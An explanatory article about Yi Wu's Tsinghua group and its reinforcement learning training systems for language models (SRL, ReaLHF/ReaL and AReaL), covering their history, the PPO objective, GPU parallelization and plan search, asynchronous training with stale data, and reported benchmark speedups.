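# Yi Wu's group at Tsinghua IIIS and its reinforcement learning systems, ReaLHF and AReaL

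## The group and the problem it works on

Yi Wu's research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing writes open-source software that uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In RL, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and is trained to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which aims to produce an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as people want, the score comes from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. In reasoning training, the tasks are mostly mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer, which a rule or a test then checks.

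The group has built a system for each. ReaLHF (2024), later called ReaL, speeds up RLHF by moving a model's parameters between GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, as training switches from one task to the next. AReaL (2025), a joint project with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, speeds up reasoning training by running text generation and learning at the same time. With both systems, whoever runs the training still chooses what to reward.

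### From multi-agent games to language models

Wu earned his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, was a researcher at OpenAI from 2019 to 2020, and is an assistant professor at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), according to the biography for his 2025 talk, *Effectively Scaling Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In an interview with KrASIA, *What will define AI?*, he dates his Tsinghua appointment to October 2018, so he worked at OpenAI after joining the faculty.

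Wu built his early reputation on research into multiplayer games. According to his Innovators Under 35 award profile, *Yi Wu*, he co-developed MADDPG and led the development of MAPPO, two widely used algorithms for training agents that cooperate or compete. He also worked on OpenAI's hide-and-seek project, in which teams of simulated agents learned to hide from and hunt each other. An older version of his Tsinghua University faculty page, *Yi Wu*, lists multi-agent RL and human-robot interaction first among his research directions, while the current version lists RL for language models first. His laboratory at IIIS is the OpenPsi Lab, and Tsinghua University's *OpenPsi Lab* page still gives its aim as AI that collaborates better with people.

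The group's first large system came out of its work on games. RL on a game requires simulating the game, running the neural network that picks each move, and updating the network on the results. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL* (for "ReaLly Scalable RL"), found that existing open libraries tied some of these jobs to the same machine, which left processors overloaded at some times and idle at others. SRL gives each job its own type of worker, which can run on whatever hardware suits it. Actor workers simulate the game on CPUs, policy workers pick the moves, and trainer workers update the network and send each new version to a parameter server, where the policy workers fetch it. Each actor worker runs several copies of the game so that it can advance one while another waits for a move.

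On hide-and-seek, SRL matched the solution quality of OpenAI's in-house system and got there three times as fast when CPUs ran the network and five times as fast when GPUs did. Mei and colleagues also solved a harder variant of the game with more than 15,000 CPU cores, which they describe as a first for academic research. They report up to 21 times the throughput (the amount of data processed per unit of time) of other academic libraries, but this maximum is a poor guide to the typical gain. SRL's design mattered more than these results for the group's later work, because AReaL also uses separate workers for generation and training, with a service that passes parameters between them.

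Zhiyu Mei and Wei Fu are joint first authors of the SRL and ReaL papers. Fu, a doctoral student of Wu's, is also first author of the AReaL paper. He describes himself on his own page "more as a programmer than a researcher". Jiaxuan Gao, second author of the AReaL paper, led the work on ASearcher, a search agent trained with AReaL. Shusheng Xu, another AReaL co-author, led a 2024 comparison of two methods for training on human preferences.

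In 2023 Wu's team founded a company, OpenPsi Inc., to commercialise RL. Its product was an assistant that edits spreadsheets from plain-language instructions. KrASIA calls the company the team founded that year Prosocial Intelligence and reports that it "later evolved into AReaL". OpenPsi and Prosocial Intelligence are most likely the same firm. The SRL and ReaL papers list Wu's affiliations as OpenPsi Inc., IIIS and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

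With AReaL, Ant Group takes the company's place. According to Ant Research's *AReaL* page, the name stands for "Ant Reasoning RL", and Ant's own RL Lab developed the system on top of the ReaLHF code. The author list in *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) supports much of this. Of the thirteen authors, nine list Ant as an affiliation and five list Tsinghua, including three who list both, and the remaining two are at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Fu worked on it as an Ant research intern. AReaL is the group's system in that Wu heads the project and his students designed much of it, but it was never purely academic.

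The balance has since shifted further towards Ant. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), from July 2026, is the most recent paper with all four names on it. It lists Fu and Gao at both Ant and Tsinghua, and Mei and Xu at Ant alone. Fu expected to finish his doctorate in June 2026, so his Tsinghua affiliation may only record where he did the work. *AREAL-DTA* (2026), from February, lists an "Ant Group-Tsinghua University joint project" among its sources of support, so university ties had not ended by then. But some of the work built on AReaL now comes from outside Wu's group. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in August, presents a faster way of sending updated weights to the machines that generate text. Its authors come from Ant, HKUST and Zhejiang University, and none are from Tsinghua.

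### One iteration of RLHF

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Reinforcement learning (RL) researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and each complete output it generates a "rollout". The most common RL algorithm for adjusting the policy is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change it.

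RLHF with PPO needs three further models besides the policy. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *ReaL*, break one iteration into six tasks on these four models:

| Task | Model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Actor (the policy) | Writes a response to each prompt in the batch |
| Inference | Reward model | Scores each response as a stand-in for human judgement |
| Inference | Reference model | Gives the probabilities that the model had before RL, so that training can penalise drifting too far from them |
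| Inference | Critic | Estimates, at each token, how well the response will score |
| Training | Actor | Adjusts its parameters towards responses that beat the critic's estimate |
| Training | Critic | Adjusts its parameters so that its estimates come closer to the scores |

The three evaluations have to wait for the responses, and the two training tasks have to wait for the evaluations. The next iteration starts from the updated actor and critic.

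These tasks put very different loads on the hardware. In generation, the model reads the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token. Each further token takes another pass, so a 1,000-token response takes about 1,000 passes in sequence. Inference takes a single pass over the finished text. Training takes a forward pass, a backward pass that computes how each parameter should change, and then an update to the parameters. PPO usually splits the batch into several minibatches and must finish updating on one before starting the next.

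Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a simpler method than PPO. It adjusts the policy directly on the preference data, with no reward model, critic or generation during training. If it worked as well as PPO, there would be much less reason to build a fast PPO system. Xu's *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a small counterexample. Suppose there are only three possible responses, the preference data favour the first over the second, and the reference model never produces the third. DPO can minimize its loss with a policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1, the second 0, and the third 0.9, because the loss only compares the first response with the second and doesn't penalize the probability of the third. PPO cannot reach this policy, because its penalty for departing from the reference model rules out the third response. The example shows that DPO can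 fail this way, which is a reason to keep using PPO, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in real models.

### Reasoning training and the PPO objective

Reasoning training needs fewer models. A rule can replace the reward model because mathematics answers and programs can be checked for correctness. AReaL does this checking on ordinary CPUs, matching strings for mathematics and running unit tests for code. Developers can also remove the reference model if they drop the penalty for drift, which the PPO objective given by Fu and colleagues does not include. Some algorithms also need no critic. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), for instance, has the policy answer each question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

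Instead, the text grows. According to Fu and colleagues, a reasoning model may generate 32,000 tokens for a single answer, and a typical training batch has 128 questions with 16 answers each, or 2,048 rollouts.

In a slightly shortened form of their notation, the standard PPO objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

$$J_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\min\Big(u_t\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\Big)\right]$$

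$$u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, $s_t$ is everything before it (the question and the answer so far), and $H$ is the number of tokens in the answer. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version that generated the answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training questions and those answers. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the token turned out than expected, so training should encourage tokens with a positive advantage and discourage those with a negative one. The probability ratio $u_t$ measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ on this token, and equals 1 when it has not moved. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number the developer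 picks.

With $\epsilon=0.2$, consider a token with an advantage of 1. If the old policy gave the token a probability of 0.10 and the current one gives it 0.15, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Raising the token's probability further doesn't change the minimum, so there is no more incentive to raise it. With an advantage of −1, the incentive to lower the token's probability ends once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the policy has instead made that token more likely, say with a ratio of 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped term and the full correction applies.

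The objective assumes that a single version of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, generated every token in the batch. Synchronous training satisfies this assumption because it alternates between generating a full batch and updating the model on it. AReaL is designed to train on rollouts from versions several updates old, which violates the assumption, so it needs a modified objective.

### Why the hardware sits idle

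A large model does not fit on one GPU, so every task above runs on many at once. There are three standard ways of dividing the work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. In training, the copies have to combine their results before each update.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so that several GPUs compute parts of the same multiplication. They have to exchange partial results at every layer, which becomes expensive as the number of GPUs grows.
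- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers and passes the intermediate results down the line. It needs less communication than tensor parallelism, but it keeps all the GPUs busy only if the data arrive in small portions, so that different stages can work on different portions.

The three can be used in any combination. For example, sixteen GPUs could hold two copies of a model, with each copy split into two pipeline stages and each stage's matrices split across four GPUs. Such a division is called a parallelization strategy.

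None of the three removes the delay caused by answers of unequal length. In a hypothetical example, four GPUs each generate one answer, and the answers take 6, 8, 10 and 40 minutes. In synchronous training the update cannot begin until the last answer is complete, so generation occupies all four GPUs for 40 minutes, or 160 GPU-minutes in total. The GPUs spend only 64 of those minutes producing text and the other 96, or 60%, waiting. A fifth GPU would only add to the waiting, because the long answer has to be generated one token at a time.

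Real systems generate many answers per GPU, which evens out the workload somewhat, but the batch still has to wait for the longest answer. *AReaL*, a conference poster by Fu, Gao and colleagues, gives the example of a batch in which most answers take 10 minutes and one takes two hours.

Memory speed also limits the benefit of adding GPUs. To produce a token, a GPU must read the model's weights from its memory, which takes the same time whether it serves one answer or a hundred. Spreading a fixed batch over more GPUs gives each GPU fewer answers to work on each time it reads the weights. Fu and colleagues note that past some point, additional GPUs stop improving throughput.

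RLHF responses are usually shorter, so GPUs waste less time waiting for the longest one, and more of the waste comes from the mix of tasks. Spreading all four models across the whole cluster in the same way loses GPU time to communication, but giving each model its own GPUs leaves those holding the reward model idle while the actor generates responses.

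## ReaLHF: moving model parameters between tasks

Earlier RLHF systems mostly used one of two layouts. DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF library, spreads every model over every GPU, while the open-source OpenRLHF gives models their own groups of GPUs. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024) profiled both in *REALHF*, the June 2024 preprint of the ReaL paper, and found that the first loses time to communication and the second to idle GPUs.

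No single parallelization strategy suits every task either. On eight GPUs, a 7-billion-parameter (7B) LLaMA model took 29.8 seconds to generate a batch with pure pipeline parallelism and 37.1 seconds with pure tensor parallelism. Training was faster with tensor parallelism, taking 5.5 seconds compared with 6.3 for pipeline parallelism. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RL training systems, cites ReaL and OpenRLHF among the work showing that strategies carried over from supervised training use GPUs poorly.

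### A separate layout for each task

ReaL uses parameter reallocation, which can move a model's parameters to other GPUs between tasks and divide them differently. DeepSpeed-Chat already did a limited version of this, rearranging the actor for generation and back for training. ReaL extends the idea to every model and task. An execution plan specifies which GPUs each of the six tasks uses and how to divide the model and data among them.

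The table gives a plan that ReaL found for a 7B actor and a 7B critic on two machines with eight GPUs each. The last column gives times for a heuristic plan that the same researchers wrote by hand. That plan runs every task on all 16 GPUs and splits each layer eight ways.

| Task | GPUs in ReaL's plan | Tensor × pipeline × data | ReaL | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor generation | All 16 | 2 × 2 × 4 | 16.3 s | 44.2 s |
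| Reward inference | Machine 1 | 2 × 1 × 4 | 6.0 s | 7.3 s |
| Reference inference | Machine 2 | 1 × 2 × 4 | 8.0 s | 7.6 s |
| Critic inference | All 16 | 1 × 2 × 8 | 4.7 s | 6.8 s |
| Actor training | Machine 1 | 2 × 4 × 1 | 26.6 s | 24.7 s |
| Critic training | Machine 2 | 4 × 2 × 1 | 28.1 s | 24.3 s |
| Whole iteration | | | 64.0 s | 122.6 s |

Nearly half of the saving comes from generation, where ReaL splits each layer between two GPUs instead of eight. Most of the rest comes from running the two training tasks at the same time. Each is slightly slower than under the heuristic plan because it has half as many GPUs, but both finish within 28.1 seconds, compared with 49.0 seconds when the heuristic plan runs them one after the other.

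### Estimating how long a plan takes

The user describes the RL algorithm as a list of tasks, giving the model, the type of task, and the inputs and outputs of each. ReaL turns the list into a graph with an arrow wherever one task needs another's output or updated parameters. The graph continues across iterations, so tasks from different iterations can also overlap. The actor needs its own update before it can write the next batch, but it does not need the critic's. In a test with a 7B actor and a 34B critic, ReaL put the two on separate machines so the actor could start on the next batch while the critic was still training on the last one. Throughput was 42% higher than with the heuristic plan. Each task still waits for the same parameters it would use without the overlap, so the overlap should not change what the model learns.

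Running a candidate plan to time it would take minutes, so ReaL estimates the time instead. Because a language model is mostly a stack of identical layers, timing one layer is enough to predict the rest. The profiler measures a layer's forward pass, backward pass and communication at input sizes that are powers of two, and the estimator interpolates between them. Profiling takes under four minutes per model, and the results can be reused in later experiments with the same model.

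The estimator then simulates the schedule. Each task starts as soon as its inputs exist and its GPUs are free, and the finishing time of the last task is the plan's estimated time. For each GPU, the estimator also adds the memory occupied throughout (gradients, optimizer states and the parameters of frozen models) to the peak memory used temporarily, such as for intermediate results and movable parameters. The whole estimate takes a few hundred microseconds per plan.

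### Searching for a plan

On 64 GPUs, each task has more than 500 possible combinations of GPUs and parallelization strategy, so six tasks give more than $500^6$, or about $1.6\times10^{16}$, plans. Even at 200 microseconds each, checking them all would take about 100,000 years. These counts already reflect ReaL's restriction that a task can use only whole machines or an even fraction of one.

ReaL therefore samples plans with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for exploring spaces too large to enumerate. It gives each plan $p$ a cost:

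$$\mathrm{cost}(p)=\begin{cases}T(p) & \text{if } M(p)<M_{\mathrm{GPU}}\\ \alpha\,T(p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(p)$ is the estimated time, $M(p)$ is the highest estimated memory use on any GPU, $M_{\mathrm{GPU}}$ is the memory a GPU has, and $\alpha$ is a large number that penalizes plans that do not fit. The search starts from the plan that gives every task its individually fastest setting. That plan often needs too much memory and overlaps nothing. At each step, the search picks a task at random, changes its GPUs and strategy, and moves from the current plan $p$ to the new plan $p'$ with probability

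$$\min\left(1,\ e^{-\beta\,(\mathrm{cost}(p')-\mathrm{cost}(p))}\right)$$

The search always accepts a faster plan and sometimes accepts a slower one, which lets it leave a plan that no single change would improve. The constant $\beta$ controls how often it accepts slower plans. If $\beta$ were 0.5 per second, for example, the search would accept a plan two seconds slower 37% of the time and one ten seconds slower less than 1% of the time. When its time runs out, it returns the best plan it has found.

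In the preprint's tests, the search found its best plan within five minutes. Mei and colleagues estimate that two minutes of searching would save 5 to 10 hours over a run of 1,600 iterations, compared with the heuristic plan.

The search is not guaranteed to find the fastest plan. The researchers describe its plans in general as close to optimal, but they could compare it with brute force only on eight GPUs, where there are few enough plans to try them all. The time estimates are also approximate, falling within 25% of measured times in the version of the paper published at the MLSys conference in 2025. That is accurate enough to reject bad plans, but the estimates can still rank two similar plans in the wrong order.

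### Moving the parameters

To carry out the plan its search has chosen, ReaL must change how a model is divided among GPUs between tasks. In the 16-GPU plan above, the actor trains as a single copy on eight GPUs, in four pipeline stages of eight layers each. For generation it needs four copies on 16 GPUs, each in two stages of 16 layers. ReaL goes through every pair of old and new stages that share layers, so the first two training stages supply the first generation stage and the last two supply the second. Within each pair, it assigns every receiving GPU the source it can reach fastest, preferably one in the same machine. The sources then broadcast their pieces in parallel. ReaL can also store parameters in a machine's main memory until a task needs them. Gradients and optimizer states are not moved.

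In the preprint's measurements, moving model parameters between tasks took only 2.2% of GPU time on average. Parameters move a few times per iteration, whereas tensor parallelism requires an exchange at every layer for every token generated.

### Measured speed

For the conference paper, the group tested LLaMA-3 models of 7B to 70B parameters on up to 128 H100 GPUs. The baselines were DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF, Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner and veRL, which was developed at the same time as ReaL. Mei and colleagues report up to 3.58 times the throughput of these baselines. The gain over their own heuristic plan averaged 54% and reached 81% when prompt and response totaled 8,192 tokens.

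The comparison with the heuristic plan is the better test of reallocation, because both plans run on the same code. The other systems use different software for generation and training, which may account for a difference in speed. The group ran veRL with PyTorch's training software, although veRL also supports Megatron-LM, the library from which ReaL takes its tensor parallelism.

Part of ReaL's speed comes from CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it with one command. This helps generation because each token requires many small operations. Mei and colleagues added CUDA graphs to ReaL in September 2024. With them, the iteration in the table takes 64.0 seconds instead of 82.2, and one with a 70B actor and a 7B critic on 128 GPUs takes 383 seconds instead of 547. The heuristic plan benefits too, so CUDA graphs do not explain ReaL's lead over it.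 The lead is larger without them, at 2.2 times the heuristic plan's speed instead of 1.9 in the smaller case and 1.7 instead of 1.4 in the larger.

The larger case also shows that reallocation can help even when tasks don't overlap. Each of the six tasks uses all 128 GPUs, and the gain comes from dividing the models differently for each task.

The June 2024 preprint reported much larger speedups, of 2.0 to 10.6 times, mainly because the baselines were weaker. It compared ReaL only with DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF, which had little or no support for tensor and pipeline parallelism. Some of its tests also enlarged the critic and reward model, which neither baseline was optimized for. Estimated times for 1,600 iterations with a 70B actor and a 70B critic were 141.5 hours for DeepSpeed-Chat, 152.8 for OpenRLHF, 21.2 for ReaL with the conventional heuristic plan and 17.0 for ReaL with its searched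 plan. Most of the speedup therefore did not come from reallocation. ReaL was already 6.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat with the heuristic plan, and the searched plan added a factor of 1.25.

ReaL can plan for algorithms other than PPO, and the conference experiments include DPO, GRPO and ReMax, with a 70B actor on 128 GPUs. These algorithms differ in how much they let the planner optimize. DPO has only two tasks, reference inference and actor training, and within an iteration the second must wait for the first. GRPO drops the critic, which removes two of PPO's six tasks. ReMax also has no critic, but it generates a second response to each prompt as a baseline, and the two generation tasks can run at the same time.

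### The DPO and PPO study

The group also used ReaL for its own research on RLHF. On the software's download page, Mei and colleagues say that the experiments for Xu's *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* were run with ReaL. In April 2024, when the study appeared, DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks, but Xu and colleagues note that the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They investigated whether DPO was really better or whether academics were getting worse results from PPO than it could produce.

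Beyond the example with three responses, they prove that any policy PPO can reach from a given set of preferences also minimizes DPO's loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimizes DPO's loss. So if PPO can reach a bad policy by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, DPO can end up with the same policy, even though it has no reward model.

They ran experiments on two sets of human preferences between chatbot answers (HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF) and two sets of programming problems (APPS and CodeContests). Besides ordinary DPO, they tested an iterative version that repeatedly generates new responses, labels them with a reward model or program tests, and trains on them. Each experiment started from a model that had already been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

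| Test | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved in five tries | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

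The chat rows are for Llama 2 7B and the programming rows for Code Llama 34B. PPO's advantage in chat was moderate. Human judges preferred its HH-RLHF answers in 45% of comparisons and DPO's in 29%, with the rest tied. The gap was far wider in programming, where the DPO model ended up writing meaningless code. But the reward in programming came from running tests, so the programming results are weak evidence about learning from human preferences.

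The abstract's claim that PPO surpasses other methods "in all cases" is too strong. Iterative DPO was slightly safer on SafeRLHF, and with the smallest Code Llama model, PPO solved fewer introductory APPS problems than supervised fine-tuning alone (29.4% versus 30.0%).

The study also shows that a poor PPO setup could easily have made DPO look better. With batches of 64 responses, basic PPO cut the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model during training raised it to 44.4%. Xu and colleagues say batch size helped most, although normalization produced a larger gain in these figures. A fast training system is most useful with large batches, because the model has to generate every response in them afresh.

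*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), published two months later, found a smaller difference. It trained models with both methods on the same preference data, and PPO scored higher by an average of 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. RL against a reward model is still in use. It is the last stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant. That stage uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but does not train on the dataset's human preference labels. Besta and colleagues note, however, that developers of reasoning models often choose GRPO over PPO, largely to save the memory the critic would use. Training with the full set of four models that the group designed ReaL for is therefore less common than it was.

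### Plans that stay fixed while outputs change

The DPO and PPO study used short responses, limited to 256 tokens for chat and 1,024 for code. ReaL's speed tests in the conference paper used random text as prompts and stopped generation only at the maximum length, so every response had the same length. This makes the comparison between systems fair but removes the delay caused by a few unusually long answers, so the reported speedups apply to uniform workloads.

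ReaL's planning depends on this uniformity too. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates require predictable tasks and that an unstable cluster or a changing task graph would break this assumption. Output length can also break it, because it changes during training. In *Nereus*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw the responses of an 8B Llama model grow from 500 to 8,000 tokens within 1,000 steps. On 16 GPUs, the training layout that was fastest at 2,000 tokens ran out of memory at 4,000, while one that still fitted at 4,000 was slower at 2,000. They list ReaL among the systems that fix their plan at startup. Their own system changes plans during the run. In a test based on real data, this cut the average time per step by 27.7% compared with a layout that could only add or remove copies of the models.

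Newer planners also choose from more options than ReaL does. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *RPEG*, report up to twice ReaL's performance with a planner that can also start scoring finished responses while others are still being generated, merge the actor and critic into one model, or let generation use parameters that are a few updates old. The last two options change the training itself as well as its speed, so they involve trade-offs.

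A better plan does little to shorten the wait for the longest answer in a batch. AReaL avoids this wait by continuing to generate answers while the model trains.

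## AReaL: generating and learning at the same time

AReaL divides its GPUs into two groups for the whole run, one to generate answers and the other to update the model. In their experiments, Fu and colleagues gave three quarters of the GPUs to generation because early tests showed faster training with that split than with equal shares. Unlike in ReaL, no GPU has to switch a model between generation and training layouts, since each group does only one job.

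A program called the rollout controller manages each rollout. It sends a question to a rollout worker, which writes an answer. The answer goes to the reward service, which checks it while the GPUs continue generating. In the experiments, a correct answer gets a reward of 5 and a wrong one −5. The controller then stores the answer and its reward in the replay buffer. Trainer workers take rollouts from the buffer, oldest first, until they have a full batch, and they use each rollout only once. After updating the model, they save the new weights to shared storage, and the controller tells the rollout workers to load them.

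The trainers still have to fit answers of very different lengths into GPU memory. The usual approach divides the batch into a fixed number of portions, and that number has to be high in case several long answers land in the same portion. AReaL sorts the answers from longest to shortest and puts each in the portion with the fewest answers that still has room for it, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per portion. This dynamic batching raised training throughput by an average of 30%.

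### When new weights arrive mid-answer

New weights usually arrive while the rollout workers are partway through many answers. The workers stop generating, load the new weights and discard the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the model doesn't have to process all of it again for every new token. The old weights produced that cache, so the workers rebuild it by running the new model over the question and the partial answer. They then continue each answer where it stopped. An answer of 20,000 tokens might contain 12,000 from one version of the model and 8,000 from the next.

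If the workers couldn't be interrupted, they would have to finish their longest answer before loading new weights. On four machines with eight GPUs each, interrupting them raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5B model and 17% for a 7B model. Sending the weights takes little time on a fast network. In tests on Nvidia H800 GPUs, it took an average of 1.9% of an iteration, according to *AReaL-Hex* (2025), which extends AReaL to clusters with more than one type of GPU.

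### Limiting how old the data can be

If generation outpaces training, finished rollouts pile up in the buffer and become stale. The controller prevents this by starting a new rollout only if

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts started so far, including the new one, $B$ is the number of rollouts in a batch, and $i$ is the model's current version number, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each training step. The developer sets $\eta$, the maximum staleness. The left side is the number of full batches ahead of the new rollout. If the trainers use rollouts in order, it is also the model's version number when they get to the new rollout.

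With $B=4$, $i=0$ and $\eta=1$, the eighth rollout may start because $\lfloor 7/4\rfloor=1$. For the ninth, $\lfloor 8/4\rfloor=2$, so it has to wait for the first update. Rollouts 1 to 4 then train version 0, and rollouts 5 to 8 train version 1, which is one update newer than the version that started them. With $\eta=0$, only four rollouts could start and the trainers would need all four, which is synchronous training.

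The rule counts rollouts but does not track the age of each one. If rollout 1 in this example is extremely long, the trainers can keep filling batches with later rollouts, so the first tokens of rollout 1 may be several versions old by the time it finishes. A small $\eta$ can also leave GPUs idle, because a few long answers can use up the allowance. Fu and colleagues recommend a large $\eta$ for speed, and used 8 for mathematics and 4 for programming.

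### A PPO objective for stale data

Standard PPO performs poorly on data this old. AReaL's replacement comes from *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021), OpenAI research on how to change PPO's batch size without changing how it learns. Hilton and colleagues noticed that the old policy in PPO's objective serves two purposes. It corrects for the data having come from a different policy, which requires the policy that generated the data. It also limits how far an update can go, and any recent policy can be used for that. Changing the batch size changes the age of the old policy, and therefore how fast the model can change, so they used a separate policy for each purpose.

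AReaL uses the resulting decoupled objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\min\Big(v_t\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(v_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\Big)\right]$$

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad v_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The behavior policy $\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}$ generated the token, and the proximal policy $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ is a recent policy that the objective uses as the center for clipping. The weight $w_t$ corrects for the difference between them, and the ratio $v_t$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the proximal policy. The other symbols mean the same as in standard PPO.

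Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The token's probability was 0.2 under the version that generated it, 0.4 under the recent version, and is 0.44 under the current one. Standard PPO compares the current version with the generating one, which gives a ratio of 2.2. The clip caps the ratio at 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. That cap corresponds to a probability of 0.24, which the model had already passed before this update began. The decoupled objective compares the current version with the recent one, which gives a ratio of 1.1, so training can keep raising the token's probability until it reaches 0.48. The objective then multiplies this ratio by 2, giving $2\times1.1=2.2$, because the generating version was half as likely as the recent version to choose this token.

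Hilton and colleagues tested the idea on 16 video games by delaying the training data. Standard PPO did worse after even a short delay, whichever of the two policies it used for both purposes. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data were about eight iterations old. Their proximal policy was a moving average of past weights, which takes too many computing resources to maintain for a large language model. AReaL instead uses the weights from the start of each training step and computes every token's probability under them once, when the batch arrives.

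Interruption creates another problem, because no single version of the model wrote the whole answer. Proposition 1 in the AReaL paper shows that some single policy would have generated the answer in exactly the same way. In the proof, the state at each position is all the text so far, which grows with every token, so no state occurs twice. A single policy can therefore follow the older version in the states where that version was writing and the newer version in the rest. Rebuilding the cache matters here because later tokens would otherwise depend on a mixture of old and new computations. AReaL doesn't have to construct the combined policy, since it needs only the probability that each token had when a worker generated it.

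The proposition justifies treating an answer generated by several model versions as the output of one behavior policy. It holds however many versions contributed and however old they are, so it doesn't show that stale data are harmless. The correction also works on one token at a time, so it doesn't adjust for how likely the current model would be to write the text before that token.

### Training hours and scores

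Fu and colleagues presented their results at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They started from Qwen models that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and trained them on H800 GPUs both with AReaL and with a synchronous mode of the same system. The first two rows of the table show scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the last two show scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

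| Model | GPUs | Score before RL | Score, synchronous | Score, AReaL | Hours, verl | Hours, synchronous | Hours, AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 128 | 29.3 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 |
| 7B | 192 | 54.3 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| 14B | 256 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 |
| 32B | 384 | 57.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 |

The paper's main claim is a speedup of up to 2.77 times. This figure comes from the 1.5B run, which took 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 in AReaL's own synchronous mode. The leading synchronous system at the time, verl, was faster than that mode at every model size. AReaL was about 2.3 times as fast as verl at 1.5B, twice as fast at 7B and 14B, and 1.5 times as fast at 32B. These comparisons use training times for verl estimated from the throughput of its May 2025 code. In separate throughput tests, AReaL scaled almost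 linearly up to 512 GPUs and reached at most 2.5 times verl's throughput, with a smaller advantage when the text was shorter.

When Fu and colleagues released the system in June 2025, they advertised a speedup "without any performance drop". The scores in the table mostly fit that description, but on the 2025 AIME the 7B model scored 47.3 with AReaL and 50.0 with synchronous training. The difference is less than one of the exam's 30 problems and could be chance, but the experiments aren't enough to tell, because Fu and colleagues ran each setting once, with the same random seed, and gave no error bars. They said repeating runs of this size would have been too expensive.

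### How much staleness training tolerates

Fu and colleagues tested the decoupled objective by training the 1.5B model with and without it for 250 steps at several staleness limits. The table gives scores on AIME 2024 and on MATH 500, a set of easier problems. Before RL, the model scored 29.3 on AIME 2024 and 84.3 on MATH 500.

| Maximum staleness | AIME 2024, standard PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled | MATH 500, standard PPO | MATH 500, decoupled |
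|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | | 89.2 | |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
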